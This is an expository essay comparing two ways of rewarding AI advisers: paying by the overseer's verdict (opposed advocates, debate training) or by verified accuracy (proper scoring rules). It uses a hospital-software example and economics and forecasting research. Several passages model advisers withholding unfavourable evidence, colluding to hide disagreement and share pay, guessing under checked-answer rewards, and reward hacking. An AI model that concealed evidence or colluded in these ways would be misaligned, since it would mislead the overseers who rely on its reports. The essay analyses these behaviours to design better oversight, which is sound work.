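# Paying AI advisers by the verdict or by verified correctness

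## Two ways to reward an adviser

An adviser gathers information and reports to an overseer, the person or body that decides. For example, courts hear expert witnesses, and airports plan around weather forecasts. The overseer usually lacks the time or knowledge to repeat the adviser's work. The overseer sees the report, but usually can't see the search behind it or anything the adviser found and left out. However, the overseer does control how the adviser is rewarded.

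Verdict pay depends on what the overseer decides, whether or not the decision is right. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages is paid this way. Accuracy pay depends on how closely the adviser's report matches the truth, which somebody checks later. Meteorologists have long graded forecasts this way. Both schemes have defenders. Some economists favour opposed advocates, each of whom earns more when its side wins, and some AI researchers would train language models to debate each other before a judge. Some developers instead train models on answers they can check. For AI the choice is practical, because developers write the reward as a formula and because models now do research that the people relying on it have no time to redo.

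### A decision about a hospital tool

Suppose a hospital has spent a year using software on some of its wards that warns staff when a patient is likely to get worse. A committee must now decide whether to expand the software to every ward, withdraw it, or keep it only on the current wards. The evidence is in alert logs, patient files and incident reports, which are far more than the committee will read. Two AI advisers, A and B, can search these records. Searching takes at least some computing time, and a two-page report looks much the same whether the adviser opened four files or four hundred.

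The committee could make the two advisers advocates. A argues for expanding the tool, B argues for withdrawing it, and each earns more when its side wins. A receives r and B receives 1 − r, where r is 1 if the committee expands the tool, 0 if it withdraws it, and one half if it changes nothing.

Or it could make them nonpartisans, who are assigned no side and told to look into both. Each then states a probability p that a full clinical review of the past year, which will take months, will find that the tool did more good than harm. Let y = 1 if the review finds this and y = 0 otherwise. Each adviser's pay depends on how close its p was to y.

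### Paying for a probability

Advisers gain by exaggerating under the obvious formula for accuracy pay, which gives each adviser the probability it assigned to whatever turns out to be true. An adviser who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it claims certainty instead, it expects 0.70. Neyman (2024) uses the example of a weather forecaster in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to show that, under this rule, anyone whose belief is above 50% does best to announce 100%.

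A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays for a stated probability so that stating one's true belief gives the highest expected pay. The best known is the Brier score, used here in the form 1 − (p − y)². An adviser who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 earns 0.91 if the reviewers find in the tool's favour and 0.51 if they don't, so it expects 0.79. If it says 1.0 it earns either 1 or 0 and expects 0.70. Retreating to 0.5 is no help either, since that earns 0.75 whatever happens. For any belief q and any stated p, the expected score is

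1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The last term is in effect a fine for misstatement, and it disappears only when p equals q.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". His original score is a penalty from 0 to 2, so lower is better. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. In the form used here, those scores are 0.79 and roughly 0.9. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956, and warn that the literature still uses scores both as rewards and as penalties. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a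 rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only best one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because an adviser gains nothing by lying but also has no incentive to be honest. The other common strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its penalty for being certain of a falsehood has no limit.

The Brier score also rewards an adviser for learning more. An adviser whose belief is 0.5 before searching expects a score of 0.75. If a thorough search is equally likely to move its belief to 0.9 or to 0.1, it expects 0.91 with the search. The search is therefore worth 0.16 to the adviser, which will search only if the cost is lower than that.

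If effort costs the adviser 0.10, the adviser keeps 0.81 after covering that cost. Economists call this surplus a rent, and the committee must give it up to get the effort. Subtracting 0.75 from every payment would cut the rent to 0.06 without changing the incentives. But an adviser who said 0.9 and turned out wrong would then owe the committee 0.56, and many advisers cannot pay a fine.

### Opposed or indifferent

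Suppose A says 0.8 and B says 0.4. The table sets out what each would earn under the two schemes.

| Committee's decision | Reviewers' finding | Verdict pay, A and B | Accuracy pay, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | More good than harm | 1 and 0 | 0.96 and 0.64 |
| Expand | No net benefit | 1 and 0 | 0.36 and 0.84 |
| Withdraw | More good than harm | 0 and 1 | 0.96 and 0.64 |
| Withdraw | No net benefit | 0 and 1 | 0.36 and 0.84 |

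Verdict pay depends only on the decision, while accuracy pay depends only on the finding. The verdict payments add up to 1 in every row, and rewards with a fixed total like this are called constant-sum. Anything that raises A's expected pay by 0.1 lowers B's by 0.1, so no bargain can leave both better off. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses constant-sum rewards to train a language model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model solves a mathematics problem in one role and criticises the solution in another. A weaker model acts as the judge, an overseer who decides only which answer or side is right. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

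The debaters' interests are exactly opposed only because their rewards add up to a fixed total. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued for rival answers to a question about a story the judge had not read. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge ended up giving their answer. Under this rule the debaters are rivals, since each wants a higher probability for their own answer. But a 50:50 verdict gives each of them −1, while a 90:10 verdict gives the winner about −0.15 and the loser about −3.32. If each were equally likely to win 90:10, both would prefer to leave the judge undecided. Splitting the reward into r and 1 − r removes that shared interest.

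When advisers are scored separately for accuracy, A's score depends only on A's number and the finding. A neither gains nor loses if B does badly, so it has no reason to sabotage B's work or point out B's mistakes.

Indifference can turn into collusion if the advisers can share their pay. Neyman traces this weakness of separate scoring to earlier work by Chun and Shachter. If A and B both say 0.6, the midpoint of their real views, their joint pay rises from 1.60 to 1.68 when the reviewers find in the tool's favour, and from 1.20 to 1.28 when they don't. The committee pays 0.08 more in either case and never learns that its advisers disagreed.

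### What counts as verified

Accuracy pay needs a truth to compare with, and the overseer can get one in several ways.

The most natural approach is to wait for the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search the web and then forecast events from Polymarket, an online market where people bet on the news. The reward is the Brier score in the same form as above, with 0.55 for failing to submit a forecast. Because the events have already happened, the training set-up has to filter out any page from after the forecast date. For live questions, the reward has to wait until the outcome is known, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as sparse and delayed. A single event also can't show that a forecast of 0.7 was wrong, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. In the hospital's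 case, if the forecast concerns next year's patients and the committee withdraws the tool, nobody will see how it would have done.

A quicker method is to check the adviser's answers against an answer key. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also train a model on a reward of 1 when its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 when it doesn't. This checked-answer reward, also called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), works only where someone already has the answer, which is common in mathematics but rare for the questions a hospital committee faces. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that it also gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model state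 its confidence along with its answer, and add a Brier term to the reward to score that confidence.

The third way is to audit a sample. The committee might have clinicians recheck one report in ten and pay only for those. If it picks the reports at random, the adviser still expects to earn the most by being honest, because every expected payment falls to a tenth of its size. The reward for searching falls too, from 0.16 to 0.016 in the earlier example, unless the committee pays ten times as much for each report it checks. Auditing only the reports that look surprising is riskier, because the adviser's number then affects whether a report is checked, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to earn the most.

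Neyman describes several schemes that pay experts by comparing their answers with one another's when the true answer will never be available. These schemes fall outside accuracy pay as defined here.

### What pay means for a trained model

"Pay" is a figure of speech when applied to a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a formula scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward, and the model may have no internal representation of it. "Belief" is also figurative here and means the probability supported by the evidence available to the model.

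Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training makes reward the model's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that it generally doesn't, and that reward is better understood as shaping the model's habits. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this argument fails even for standard training methods, since training can produce a model that itself learns. We can compare the two schemes without settling this, using only the weaker claim that training strengthens whatever behaviour the formula scored highly.

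That claim also depends on the training procedure, which can change the formula's effect. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the average does no harm, but dividing by the standard deviation can do harm.

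If reports cluster around 0.7 and 0.7 is also the honest answer, a small change in p moves the Brier score more than twice as far when y is 0 as when y is 1. The scores therefore spread more widely when y is 0, so the division shrinks them more and that outcome counts for less in training. By the formula Ye and colleagues derive, training then pulls the reports towards about 0.84. A developer can therefore choose a proper scoring rule and still train for overconfidence. Ye and colleagues' remedy is to leave out the division.

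### Search, withholding and opposition

A committee choosing between the schemes would want to know how hard each one makes the advisers search, what it leads them to withhold, and whether it keeps their interests opposed. The same questions apply to any scheme for rewarding advisers, whether they are people or models.

To produce a good report, an adviser must search well and report candidly. Ye and colleagues accordingly divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the distance between the best forecast that all the available records would support and the best forecast from what the adviser actually found. The reporting gap is the distance between that second forecast and the number the adviser states. A single score combines both gaps, so the overseer can't tell which one caused a poor score.

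Withholding matters most with hard evidence, which an adviser can hide but not forge. A time-stamped incident report is hard evidence if the committee can check it against the hospital's system. Quotations were also hard evidence in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The software marked verbatim quotations from the story, so a debater could leave out an awkward passage but could not invent a helpful one.

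Suppose A, arguing for expansion under verdict pay, finds an incident report in which the tool missed a dying patient. Disclosing the report would lower r, so A has a reason to withhold it. The committee must then hope that B, which has a strong reason to look for the report, finds it too. A nonpartisan adviser paid for accuracy loses nothing by disclosing the report. But if the committee pays only for the probability, the adviser gains nothing by disclosing it either, and may lower the probability it reports without mentioning the incident.

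So a scheme can do well on one count and badly on another. Advocates may search hard because each expects to use only half of what turns up. A nonpartisan may report honestly but have little to report, because it stopped after four files when the expected gain in score from a fifth didn't justify the effort. Opposition is useful mainly as a remedy for withheld evidence. If A withholds something it found, B's opposition protects the committee only if B can find it too. If both advisers are copies of one model and run the same searches, they can be fully opposed and still miss the same file.

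## Advocates paid when the decision goes their way

Opposed advisers can expose what each other withholds. Economists have also defended opposition because it motivates advisers to search for evidence. The standard argument comes from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). In their model, an overseer needs evidence on both sides of a question, can't watch its advisers search, and can reward them only according to what it decides. They argue that the overseer does better with two advocates than with one nonpartisan adviser, because a nonpartisan who has found evidence for one side may lose its pay by finding evidence for the other.

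*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), a lecture on how governments divide their work, contains an early version of this idea. A labour ministry defends wage earners, an environment ministry defends the environment, and no ministry is responsible for maximising overall welfare. Tirole asked why a sensible government would organise itself this way.

### Two causes and three decisions

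The overseer can act on cause A, act on cause B, or keep the status quo. In the hospital's case, A is a reason to expand the tool to every ward and B is a reason to withdraw it. One, both or neither of these reasons may exist. If only one exists, the committee should act on it. If neither exists, or if both exist and cancel out, the committee should keep the tool where it is.

An adviser who looks into one cause spends effort worth K and finds evidence with probability x. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model and define x as the chance that the reason exists times the chance that a search then finds it. If each reason exists half the time, and a search finds 60% of the reasons that exist, x is 0.3. Advisers can't forge evidence, so a search for a reason that doesn't exist finds nothing.

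A search that finds nothing can still change the decision, so the committee needs searches on both sides. Suppose it has evidence for expanding, and mistakenly expanding would be twice as bad as mistakenly leaving the tool where it is. If nobody has looked for reasons to withdraw, there is still a 50% chance that one exists, and the committee should leave the tool where it is. After an unsuccessful search, the chance falls to about 29%, and the committee should expand.

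The committee can set one payment for expanding, another for withdrawing and a third for changing nothing, and none of them can be negative. The figures below come from setting K = 1 and x = 0.3 in the model, for which Tirole gives only the algebra.

### Why a nonpartisan stops early

Take first a nonpartisan who can't hide what it finds. The table gives the chance of each decision.

| What the nonpartisan does | Expand | Withdraw | No change |
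|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for neither cause | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Searches for reasons to expand | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Searches for both causes | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The committee pays this adviser an amount w for a change in either direction. It pays nothing when nothing changes, since the adviser could otherwise earn money by doing nothing. On average, the adviser then earns 0.3w − 1 from one search and 0.42w − 2 from two.

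The second search has a 21% chance of finding evidence where the first found none. It also has a 9% chance of cancelling a finding that would have earned the payment. On balance it adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of being paid. In symbols the gain is x(1 − x) − x², or x(1 − 2x), so the adviser searches twice only if w is at least

K / [x(1 − 2x)],

which is 8.33 here. The committee then expects to pay 3.50 for effort that costs 2, and the adviser keeps a rent of 1.50. If the committee offered 5, the adviser would clear 0.5 with one search and 0.1 with two, and would stop at one.

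The problem gets worse as searching gets easier. If x is 0.6, one search changes the decision 60% of the time and two searches change it 48% of the time, so the second search takes effort and lowers the adviser's chance of being paid. Tirole concludes that no payment works when x is above one half. None works at exactly one half either, because the second search doesn't raise the chance of payment.

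This calculation assumes that the adviser commits to both searches before seeing either result. An adviser that searches step by step, as software agents usually do, can stop when it finds something. Once it has a reason to expand, looking for a reason to withdraw can only lose it the payment, so no reward for a change, however large, would make it continue.

### Splitting the work between advocates

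Advocate A now searches only for reasons to expand the tool, and earns w if the committee expands it. Advocate B searches only for reasons to withdraw it, and earns w if the committee does so. If B searches, the chance that A finds something and B doesn't is x(1 − x), or 0.21. For A to search too, w must therefore be at least K/[x(1 − x)], which is 4.76. Tirole gives the same formula. At that w, each advocate's expected pay is 1, which just covers its effort, so the committee gets both searches for an expected 2 and pays no rent. If B didn't search, A would win 30% of the time and have even more reason to search.

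The findings still cancel in 9% of cases. But A's search can no longer cancel a finding A was counting on, so it can only help A.

The committee couldn't get this result by dividing the work and paying both advisers whenever the decision changed. A's search would sometimes cancel B's finding, and neither would be paid. The committee would have to offer each adviser 8.33, and it would expect to pay 7 in total.

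In other cases, dividing the work is enough. Stephenson (2011), writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a decision that depends on two pieces of information. Having both is worth 10 to the overseer and to every adviser, having one is worth 3, and each costs 6 to obtain. A single adviser does nothing, because the pair would cost it 12. With two advisers, if each expects the other to supply one piece, supplying the second gains it 7 at a cost of 6, so both do the work. If each expects the other to be idle, both stay idle. Stephenson's advisers share a goal, and their findings complement each other. When findings overlap, he expects each extra adviser to weaken the others' incentive to search, because each can hope that another will do the work.

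Rivalry by itself makes advocates less willing to search. A lone advocate will search for a reward of K/x, or 3.33, but an advocate with a rival needs 4.76 because the rival may cancel what it finds. If the committee offered 4, a lone advocate would search, but two rivals wouldn't both do so. Dur, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, likewise finds in a model of political advisers that competition makes them less willing to produce information. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model search because the committee pays them enough to make up for the rivalry.

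The advocates' interests also aren't exactly opposed, because the total payment isn't fixed. The committee pays 4.76 when it changes something and nothing when it doesn't. If B agreed to stay idle, A would expect a surplus of 0.43 and could share it with B. B would lose nothing by agreeing, since its own search only breaks even, but the committee would never hear the case for withdrawal.

### Letting the nonpartisan hide evidence

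A nonpartisan costs less if the committee lets it hide evidence. When it finds a reason to expand and a reason to withdraw, it can show only one and still bring about a change. With two searches, it now earns the payment 51% of the time instead of 42%. The second search adds 21 percentage points to its chance of being paid, so a payment of 4.76 is enough, which agrees with a condition Tirole gives in a footnote. The expected bill is 2.43, including a rent of 0.43.

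In 9% of cases, however, the adviser suppresses one of two conflicting findings, and the committee changes something it should have left alone. The committee saves 1.07 on average compared with paying 8.33 to a nonpartisan who can't hide anything. This saving outweighs the mistakes if each one costs the committee less than about 12 times as much as a single search. Two advocates are better than either arrangement because they cost 2 and hide nothing.

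An adviser that searches step by step stops at the first finding, so it doesn't need to suppress anything. The committee still makes the same mistaken changes, and an auditor checking the adviser's files would find no hidden report.

The advocates hide nothing only because each is assumed to find only favourable evidence. Tirole briefly considers what happens without this assumption. An environment ministry may discover that pollution is expensive to curb, and it has no reason to publish that. If A likewise keeps quiet about a death that the tool missed, and B finds nothing, the committee leaves the tool in place when it should withdraw it. Tirole therefore expects advocates to leave too much unchanged and a single adviser to change too much. For software that may be missing dying patients, leaving things unchanged could easily be the worse mistake.

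### When one side's evidence comes in first

In the basic model, the advocates search at the same time and see each other's results only at the end. Beniers and colleagues instead give them two periods and reveal any first-period findings before the second begins. Suppose A finds a reason to expand and B has found nothing yet. B can now at best keep the tool where it is, and a contract that pays only for change gives B nothing for that. B therefore stops searching, and the committee never learns whether there was a case against expansion.

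To keep B searching, the committee must also pay for the status quo. B's second search is less likely to succeed than its first, because the first failure suggests there may be nothing to find. With the numbers above, the chance drops from 0.30 to 0.17, so B needs 5.83 when nothing changes. But B might then earn 5.83 without searching, so by Beniers and colleagues' formula it must get twice as much, 11.67, for a withdrawal. Each advocate ends up with a rent of 4.13.

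These payments have the same form as the hospital's r and 1 − r, with a fixed total of 11.67. Constant-sum pay is therefore the cheapest contract in this setting, but it is still expensive. Even with a single period of search, the fixed total would have to be 6.67, compared with an expected 2 for advocates paid only for a change. Under a fixed total, the two advocates could also agree to stay idle and still collect half each, though this agreement is harder to keep because either could gain by secretly breaking it.

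Another advantage of a fixed total is that the committee's bill doesn't depend on its decision. Under the cheaper contract, the committee owes 4.76 if it changes something and nothing if it doesn't, so it may be tempted to leave things alone. Dewatripont and Tirole avoid this problem by letting the overseer commit in advance. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) single out this commitment as a difference from their own model.

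The committee can avoid most of the rent by making the advocates take turns. A searches first, and the committee sets B's terms after seeing the result. If A found a reason to expand, B earns 3.33 when the committee changes nothing. If A found nothing, B earns 3.33 for a withdrawal. Either way, B earns money exactly when it finds something, so paying for the decision is the same as paying for evidence. A earns 4.76 for an expansion, and neither advocate keeps a rent.

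The drawback is that each advocate has searched for only one period. Giving each advocate two periods takes four in total, and each then keeps a rent of 0.75, because the payment has to be high enough to make the less promising second search worthwhile.

Beniers and colleagues show that if the committee tried to save time by letting both advocates search at once, and offered B a better contract if A succeeded early, both would put off their work until the second period. They suggest that the committee instead bring in a third adviser on new terms. This means another salary if the advisers are people, but may only require starting another copy of the model if they are AIs.

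### If the overseer can pay for evidence

The case for advocates in this model rests on the assumption that the committee can't pay for evidence directly. If it could, it would offer a nonpartisan 3.33 for each finding, whichever side the finding favoured. The nonpartisan would search twice, disclose everything and cost 2 on average, the same as two advocates. Tirole says as much, but defends the assumption on the grounds that evidence is hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. A client, for example, pays a lawyer according to the damages, not the quality of the argument. He also admits to overstating the point, since people close to a decision remember who argued well, which can help a career. The model also leaves out payment according to how the decision turns out, which would be another way around the problem.

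Stephenson agrees that paying for the quantity or quality of evidence would probably be better, but that an overseer sometimes can't do this. The overseer may then have to steer research by refusing to consider some of the results. In his example, an agency can spend 12 to study a regulation's environmental benefits, which would improve the decision by 12.5, or spend 4 to study its economic costs, which would improve it by 5. The agency prefers to study the economic costs, because its net gain is 1 instead of 0.5. If the legislature forbids the agency to consider economic costs, the agency studies the benefits, and the legislature gets the more useful research.

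Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisan advisers cost less than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates, even if contracts can depend on the information advisers provide as well as on the decision. This challenges the idea that advocates are useful only when nobody can pay for evidence. In the simple model, paying for each finding already solves the problem of findings that cancel out, so that problem can't explain Kim's result.

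One possible explanation is that partisans care who wins. If A valued an expansion at 1 for its own sake, and B was also searching, A would search for a payment of 2.63 per finding instead of 3.33. Similarly, an environmental group will often look for pollution for less money than a consultant would. A language model told to argue for expansion has no such interest unless its training has produced one, so using AI advocates may not save this money.

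### Which AI advisers fit the model

In Beniers and colleagues' version, the overseer can see the evidence but can't prove to an outsider, such as a court, what it was, so it can't write an enforceable contract based on it. A developer who trains a model doesn't need a court, because the developer computes the reward and can base it on anything the software can recognise. If the hospital's system can confirm that an incident report is genuine, the developer can reward the model for each report it discloses, whether the report supports the tool or counts against it.

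Rewarding the model for how much a report matters is harder. A model that earns a reward for every report might submit five accounts of the same night, or pad its findings with trivial complaints. To prevent this, someone has to judge how important each report is. If the judge knows too little to do that well, the model earns its reward by impressing the judge, which is close to rewarding it for the verdict.

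The developer can also see much of the search. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the overseer can't observe effort at all, but software can log every query an AI adviser runs and every file it opens. Stephenson argues that an overseer can get both good research and good decisions by making an agent's freedom to decide depend on its research effort. Logs are only a rough measure of effort, though, because a model can open 400 files and use only four of them.

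The assumption fits AI advisers best when their reward depends only on the decision. A company might charge a client for an AI adviser only if the client acts on its advice. If that adviser is a nonpartisan, the model predicts that it will stop searching at the first good reason to act. A developer might instead train an adviser on whether users accept its recommendations. If users readily accept advice to change nothing, that adviser can earn its reward without searching at all. Debate training also rewards only the decision, but it assigns the sides to different advisers, as Dewatripont and Tirole recommend.

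Rent matters less in training than in a contract, because a developer can multiply a reward by ten without spending more money. The reward's size matters only relative to any penalty for long searches, and the developer sets both. So the gap between 4.76 and 8.33 is a weak argument for using advocates in training. The argument for advocates is much stronger when x is above one half, or when the adviser can stop after its first finding, because a larger reward doesn't help in either case.

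Capable AI advisers with full records to search may often be in that position. A year of alert logs from a busy hospital almost certainly contains both patients the tool helped and patients it missed. But this makes the model's rule that two findings cancel less plausible. If x were 0.9, both advocates would find something 81% of the time, and a committee that followed the rule would almost always keep the status quo. A real committee would want to know how many patients were in each group and how badly the errors hurt them, and an advocate paid only for winning has little reason to estimate either fairly.

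## A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule

Advocates are most useful when the overseer can base pay only on the decision. If the hospital committee can wait for the clinical review, it can hire one nonpartisan adviser and use a proper scoring rule to set the pay for the adviser's forecast. Under any such rule, the adviser maximizes its expected pay by reporting honestly, but some rules give it a much stronger incentive to search for evidence than others.

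### What a second search is worth

Suppose the adviser starts with a probability of 0.5 that the review will favour the tool. Each search of the records produces a sign for or against the tool. The sign is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent across searches. After one search, the adviser's probability is 0.8 or 0.2. The second sign matches the first 68% of the time, which moves the probability to about 0.94 or 0.06. Otherwise the two signs cancel, and the probability returns to 0.5.

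The table compares the Brier score with a simpler rule that pays 1 for a correct guess of the review's finding and 0 for a wrong one. Both rules are proper, though the simpler one requires the forecaster to say only which finding is more likely. The figures exclude the cost of searching.

| Searches | Expected Brier score | Expected pay for a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
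| 2 | 0.882 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.896 |

Under the Brier score, the first search earns the adviser 0.09 and the second about 0.042. When the committee pays for a right guess, the first search earns 0.30 and the second earns nothing, because the second sign either confirms the adviser's guess or leaves a toss-up, where changing the guess doesn't improve its chance of being right.

The difference comes from the shape of the two rules. Let G(q) be the expected score of an adviser who believes q and reports it. A search replaces one belief with several possible beliefs that average out to the old one, so its value is the average of G after the search minus G before it. If G is a straight line over that range, the adviser gains nothing by searching. The more sharply G curves upwards, the more the adviser gains. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) credits McCarthy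 with showing that a rule is proper when its G is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. An adviser paid this way therefore never expects to lose by learning something for free.

For the Brier score, G(q) is 1 − q(1 − q), which has a constant second derivative, so the expected gain from a search is exactly the variance of the belief it produces. The first search moves the belief up or down by 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.3², or 0.09. For the right-guess rule, G is two straight lines that meet at 0.5. The first search raises the expected score because its two possible results fall on opposite sides of 0.5. The second search starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.94 or 0.5, which are on the same line, so it doesn't raise the expected score.

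The right-guess rule can still lead to more searching than the Brier score, because a second search that earns nothing by itself can make a third worthwhile. If each search costs 0.06, an adviser paid by the Brier score searches once and stops. An adviser paid for a right guess does best to continue until one side leads by two signs. This takes just under three searches on average and makes its guess right 94% of the time, up from 80% after one search. But an adviser that looks only one search ahead will also stop after the first.

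### Putting the bend where the adviser starts

Li and colleagues look for the rule that gives an adviser the strongest incentive to search. Their adviser makes one choice, whether to search, and the overseer knows the adviser's starting belief. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1, since the overseer could otherwise strengthen any incentive by multiplying the payments. They maximise how much searching raises the adviser's expected payment. This increase is also the highest cost at which the adviser would still search.

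The best rule is V-shaped, meaning that G consists of two straight lines that meet at the starting belief. When the starting belief is 0.5, the right-guess rule has this shape, and no rule with the same limits can make the first search worth more than 0.30.

If the adviser starts with a belief of 0.8 that the review will be favourable, the bend has to move to 0.8. The committee can do this by asking whether the chance of a favourable review is above or below 0.8. It pays 1 if the adviser says "below" and the review goes against the tool, and 0.25 if the adviser says "above" and the review favours it. At a belief of 0.8, either answer has an expected payment of 0.2. One more search is then worth 0.12, compared with 0.042 under the Brier score. The rule pays more for correctly predicting the less likely result. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that when students grade each other's work,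 a good rule gives more credit for spotting a rare mistake.

This rule gives an adviser whose starting belief is 0.5 no reason to make a first search, because it expects to be paid 0.5 whether or not it searches. So the committee has to know the adviser's starting belief, which it can estimate from past cases. It doesn't need to know what the search might turn up. By Li and colleagues' bound, an estimate that is off by 0.02 lowers the value of a search by at most 0.06.

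The Brier score can do much worse than the best rule when a search is expected to change the adviser's belief only slightly. If the best rule would make a search worth c, the Brier score may make it worth only c². In the example, these figures are 0.30 and 0.09. If a search would move the adviser from 0.5 to only 0.51 or 0.49, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. An adviser deciding whether to open one more routine file is often in this position. Still, Li and colleagues show that when a committee doesn't know the starting belief, no rule can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier score guarantees.

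The committee also learns less from a V-shaped rule. An adviser who believes 0.8 earns the same by saying 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99, since all three are on the same side of the bend. Li and colleagues point out that the overseer can mix in a little of a strictly proper rule. With 5% Brier score and 95% right-guess rule, the first search is still worth about 0.29, and the adviser again does best only by reporting its true belief. But an adviser who believes 0.8 and says 0.9 then loses only 0.0005, so a committee that needs an exact probability would want a larger share of the Brier score.

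### A cheaper contract for one search

A committee that knows what a search costs may care more about how much it pays than about how strong the incentive is. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) look for the rule that gets a forecaster to do one search at the lowest expected payment. Payments cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. The best rule again has a sharp point at the starting belief, and they extend it to questions with more than two possible answers.

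Suppose one search costs 0.10 and gives the 80% sign. The cheapest contract pays 0.33 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the adviser searches, it expects to be paid 0.27, which leaves 0.17 after the cost, the same as it expects from guessing blindly. The committee could scale up the Brier score until searching raised the expected payment by 0.10, but it would then expect to pay 0.93. Most of that would be rent, because the Brier score pays generously for a forecast of 0.5 that took no work.

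The committee may also want answers to several questions, such as whether the tool cut deaths or overloaded the nurses. The obvious method is to average the scores for each answer. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each starting at a probability of 0.5, and reading the records has a one-in-ten chance of settling each one independently. If the committee averages the ten right-guess scores, reading the records raises the expected average by only 0.05.

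Li and colleagues suggest letting the adviser read the records and then choose which answer to be scored on. The adviser then has a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer for certain, and reading is worth 0.33. They show that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive, whereas the shortfall from averaging the scores can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

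That solution assumes that one effort covers every question. If each question needs its own search, the adviser can stop as soon as it has settled one. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) examines advisers who choose which tasks to work on, and Li and colleagues describe its remedy as requiring several correct predictions instead of one. The paper also considers adding up the scores for separate tasks and cutting off the total at zero and at the budget. The cut-offs can remove the incentive to report honestly even if every separate score is proper, so the designer must account for them when choosing the scores.

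### Paying for precision

Many advisers choose how much to search as well as whether to search. Kent Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989) is an early model of this choice. As Li and colleagues describe it, the overseer wants to minimise squared forecasting error, and the adviser can pay for a more accurate forecast. The best rule belongs to the quadratic family, which includes the Brier score. This doesn't contradict the V-shaped rule, because Osband's result depends on his restrictions on which rules are permitted.

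Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, consider an overseer who doesn't know what kind of evidence the adviser can get. They look for the rule that maximises the value of a search in the worst case the overseer considers possible. They limit only the expected payment to an honest adviser, which allows the logarithmic rule, where the penalty for a single forecast has no limit.

Chen and Yu also find that a V-shaped rule is best for a yes-or-no question if the overseer knows what the evidence could show. When the adviser can keep refining its forecast and each new piece of evidence changes it less than the last, the quadratic rule gives the best guarantee among smooth rules. Its curvature is the same at every forecast, which helps because the overseer doesn't know what the adviser will believe when it considers another search.

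The logarithmic rule is best when the adviser learns by counting. Suppose the adviser reads alerts one at a time, sees whether each was justified, and forecasts the probability q that another randomly drawn alert is justified. After n alerts, reading one more changes q by an amount with variance of roughly q(1 − q)/n². Under the Brier score, the next alert raises the adviser's expected score by that variance, which is about five times as large when q is 0.5 as when it is 0.95. The logarithmic rule curves more steeply near 0 and 1, which makes up for the smaller changes in q there, so the next alert raises the expected score by about 1/(2n²) whatever the value of q.

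*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an adviser who pays for each flip of a coin and stops when another flip isn't worth the cost. The adviser knows nothing about the coin at the start, and the overseer wants the adviser's final estimate to have the smallest possible error. As the cost of a flip approaches zero, a single number, the incentivization index, ranks every scoring rule by how accurate its forecasts will be. The best rule depends on how the overseer measures error. Neyman's thesis presents simple polynomial rules that score almost as well on the index as the best rule.

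By a rough calculation, the committee's cost rises steeply with the precision it wants. Under the Brier score, an adviser with a small cost c per alert stops after reading about √(q(1 − q)/c) alerts, where q is the true rate. If c is 0.0001, it reads about 50 alerts when q is 0.5 and 22 when q is 0.95. After 50 alerts, its estimate is typically off by about 0.07. Halving that error takes four times as many alerts, which would require the committee to multiply the adviser's pay by 16. A committee that needs a very precise figure may do better to pay for the search directly, if it can check that the adviser did it.

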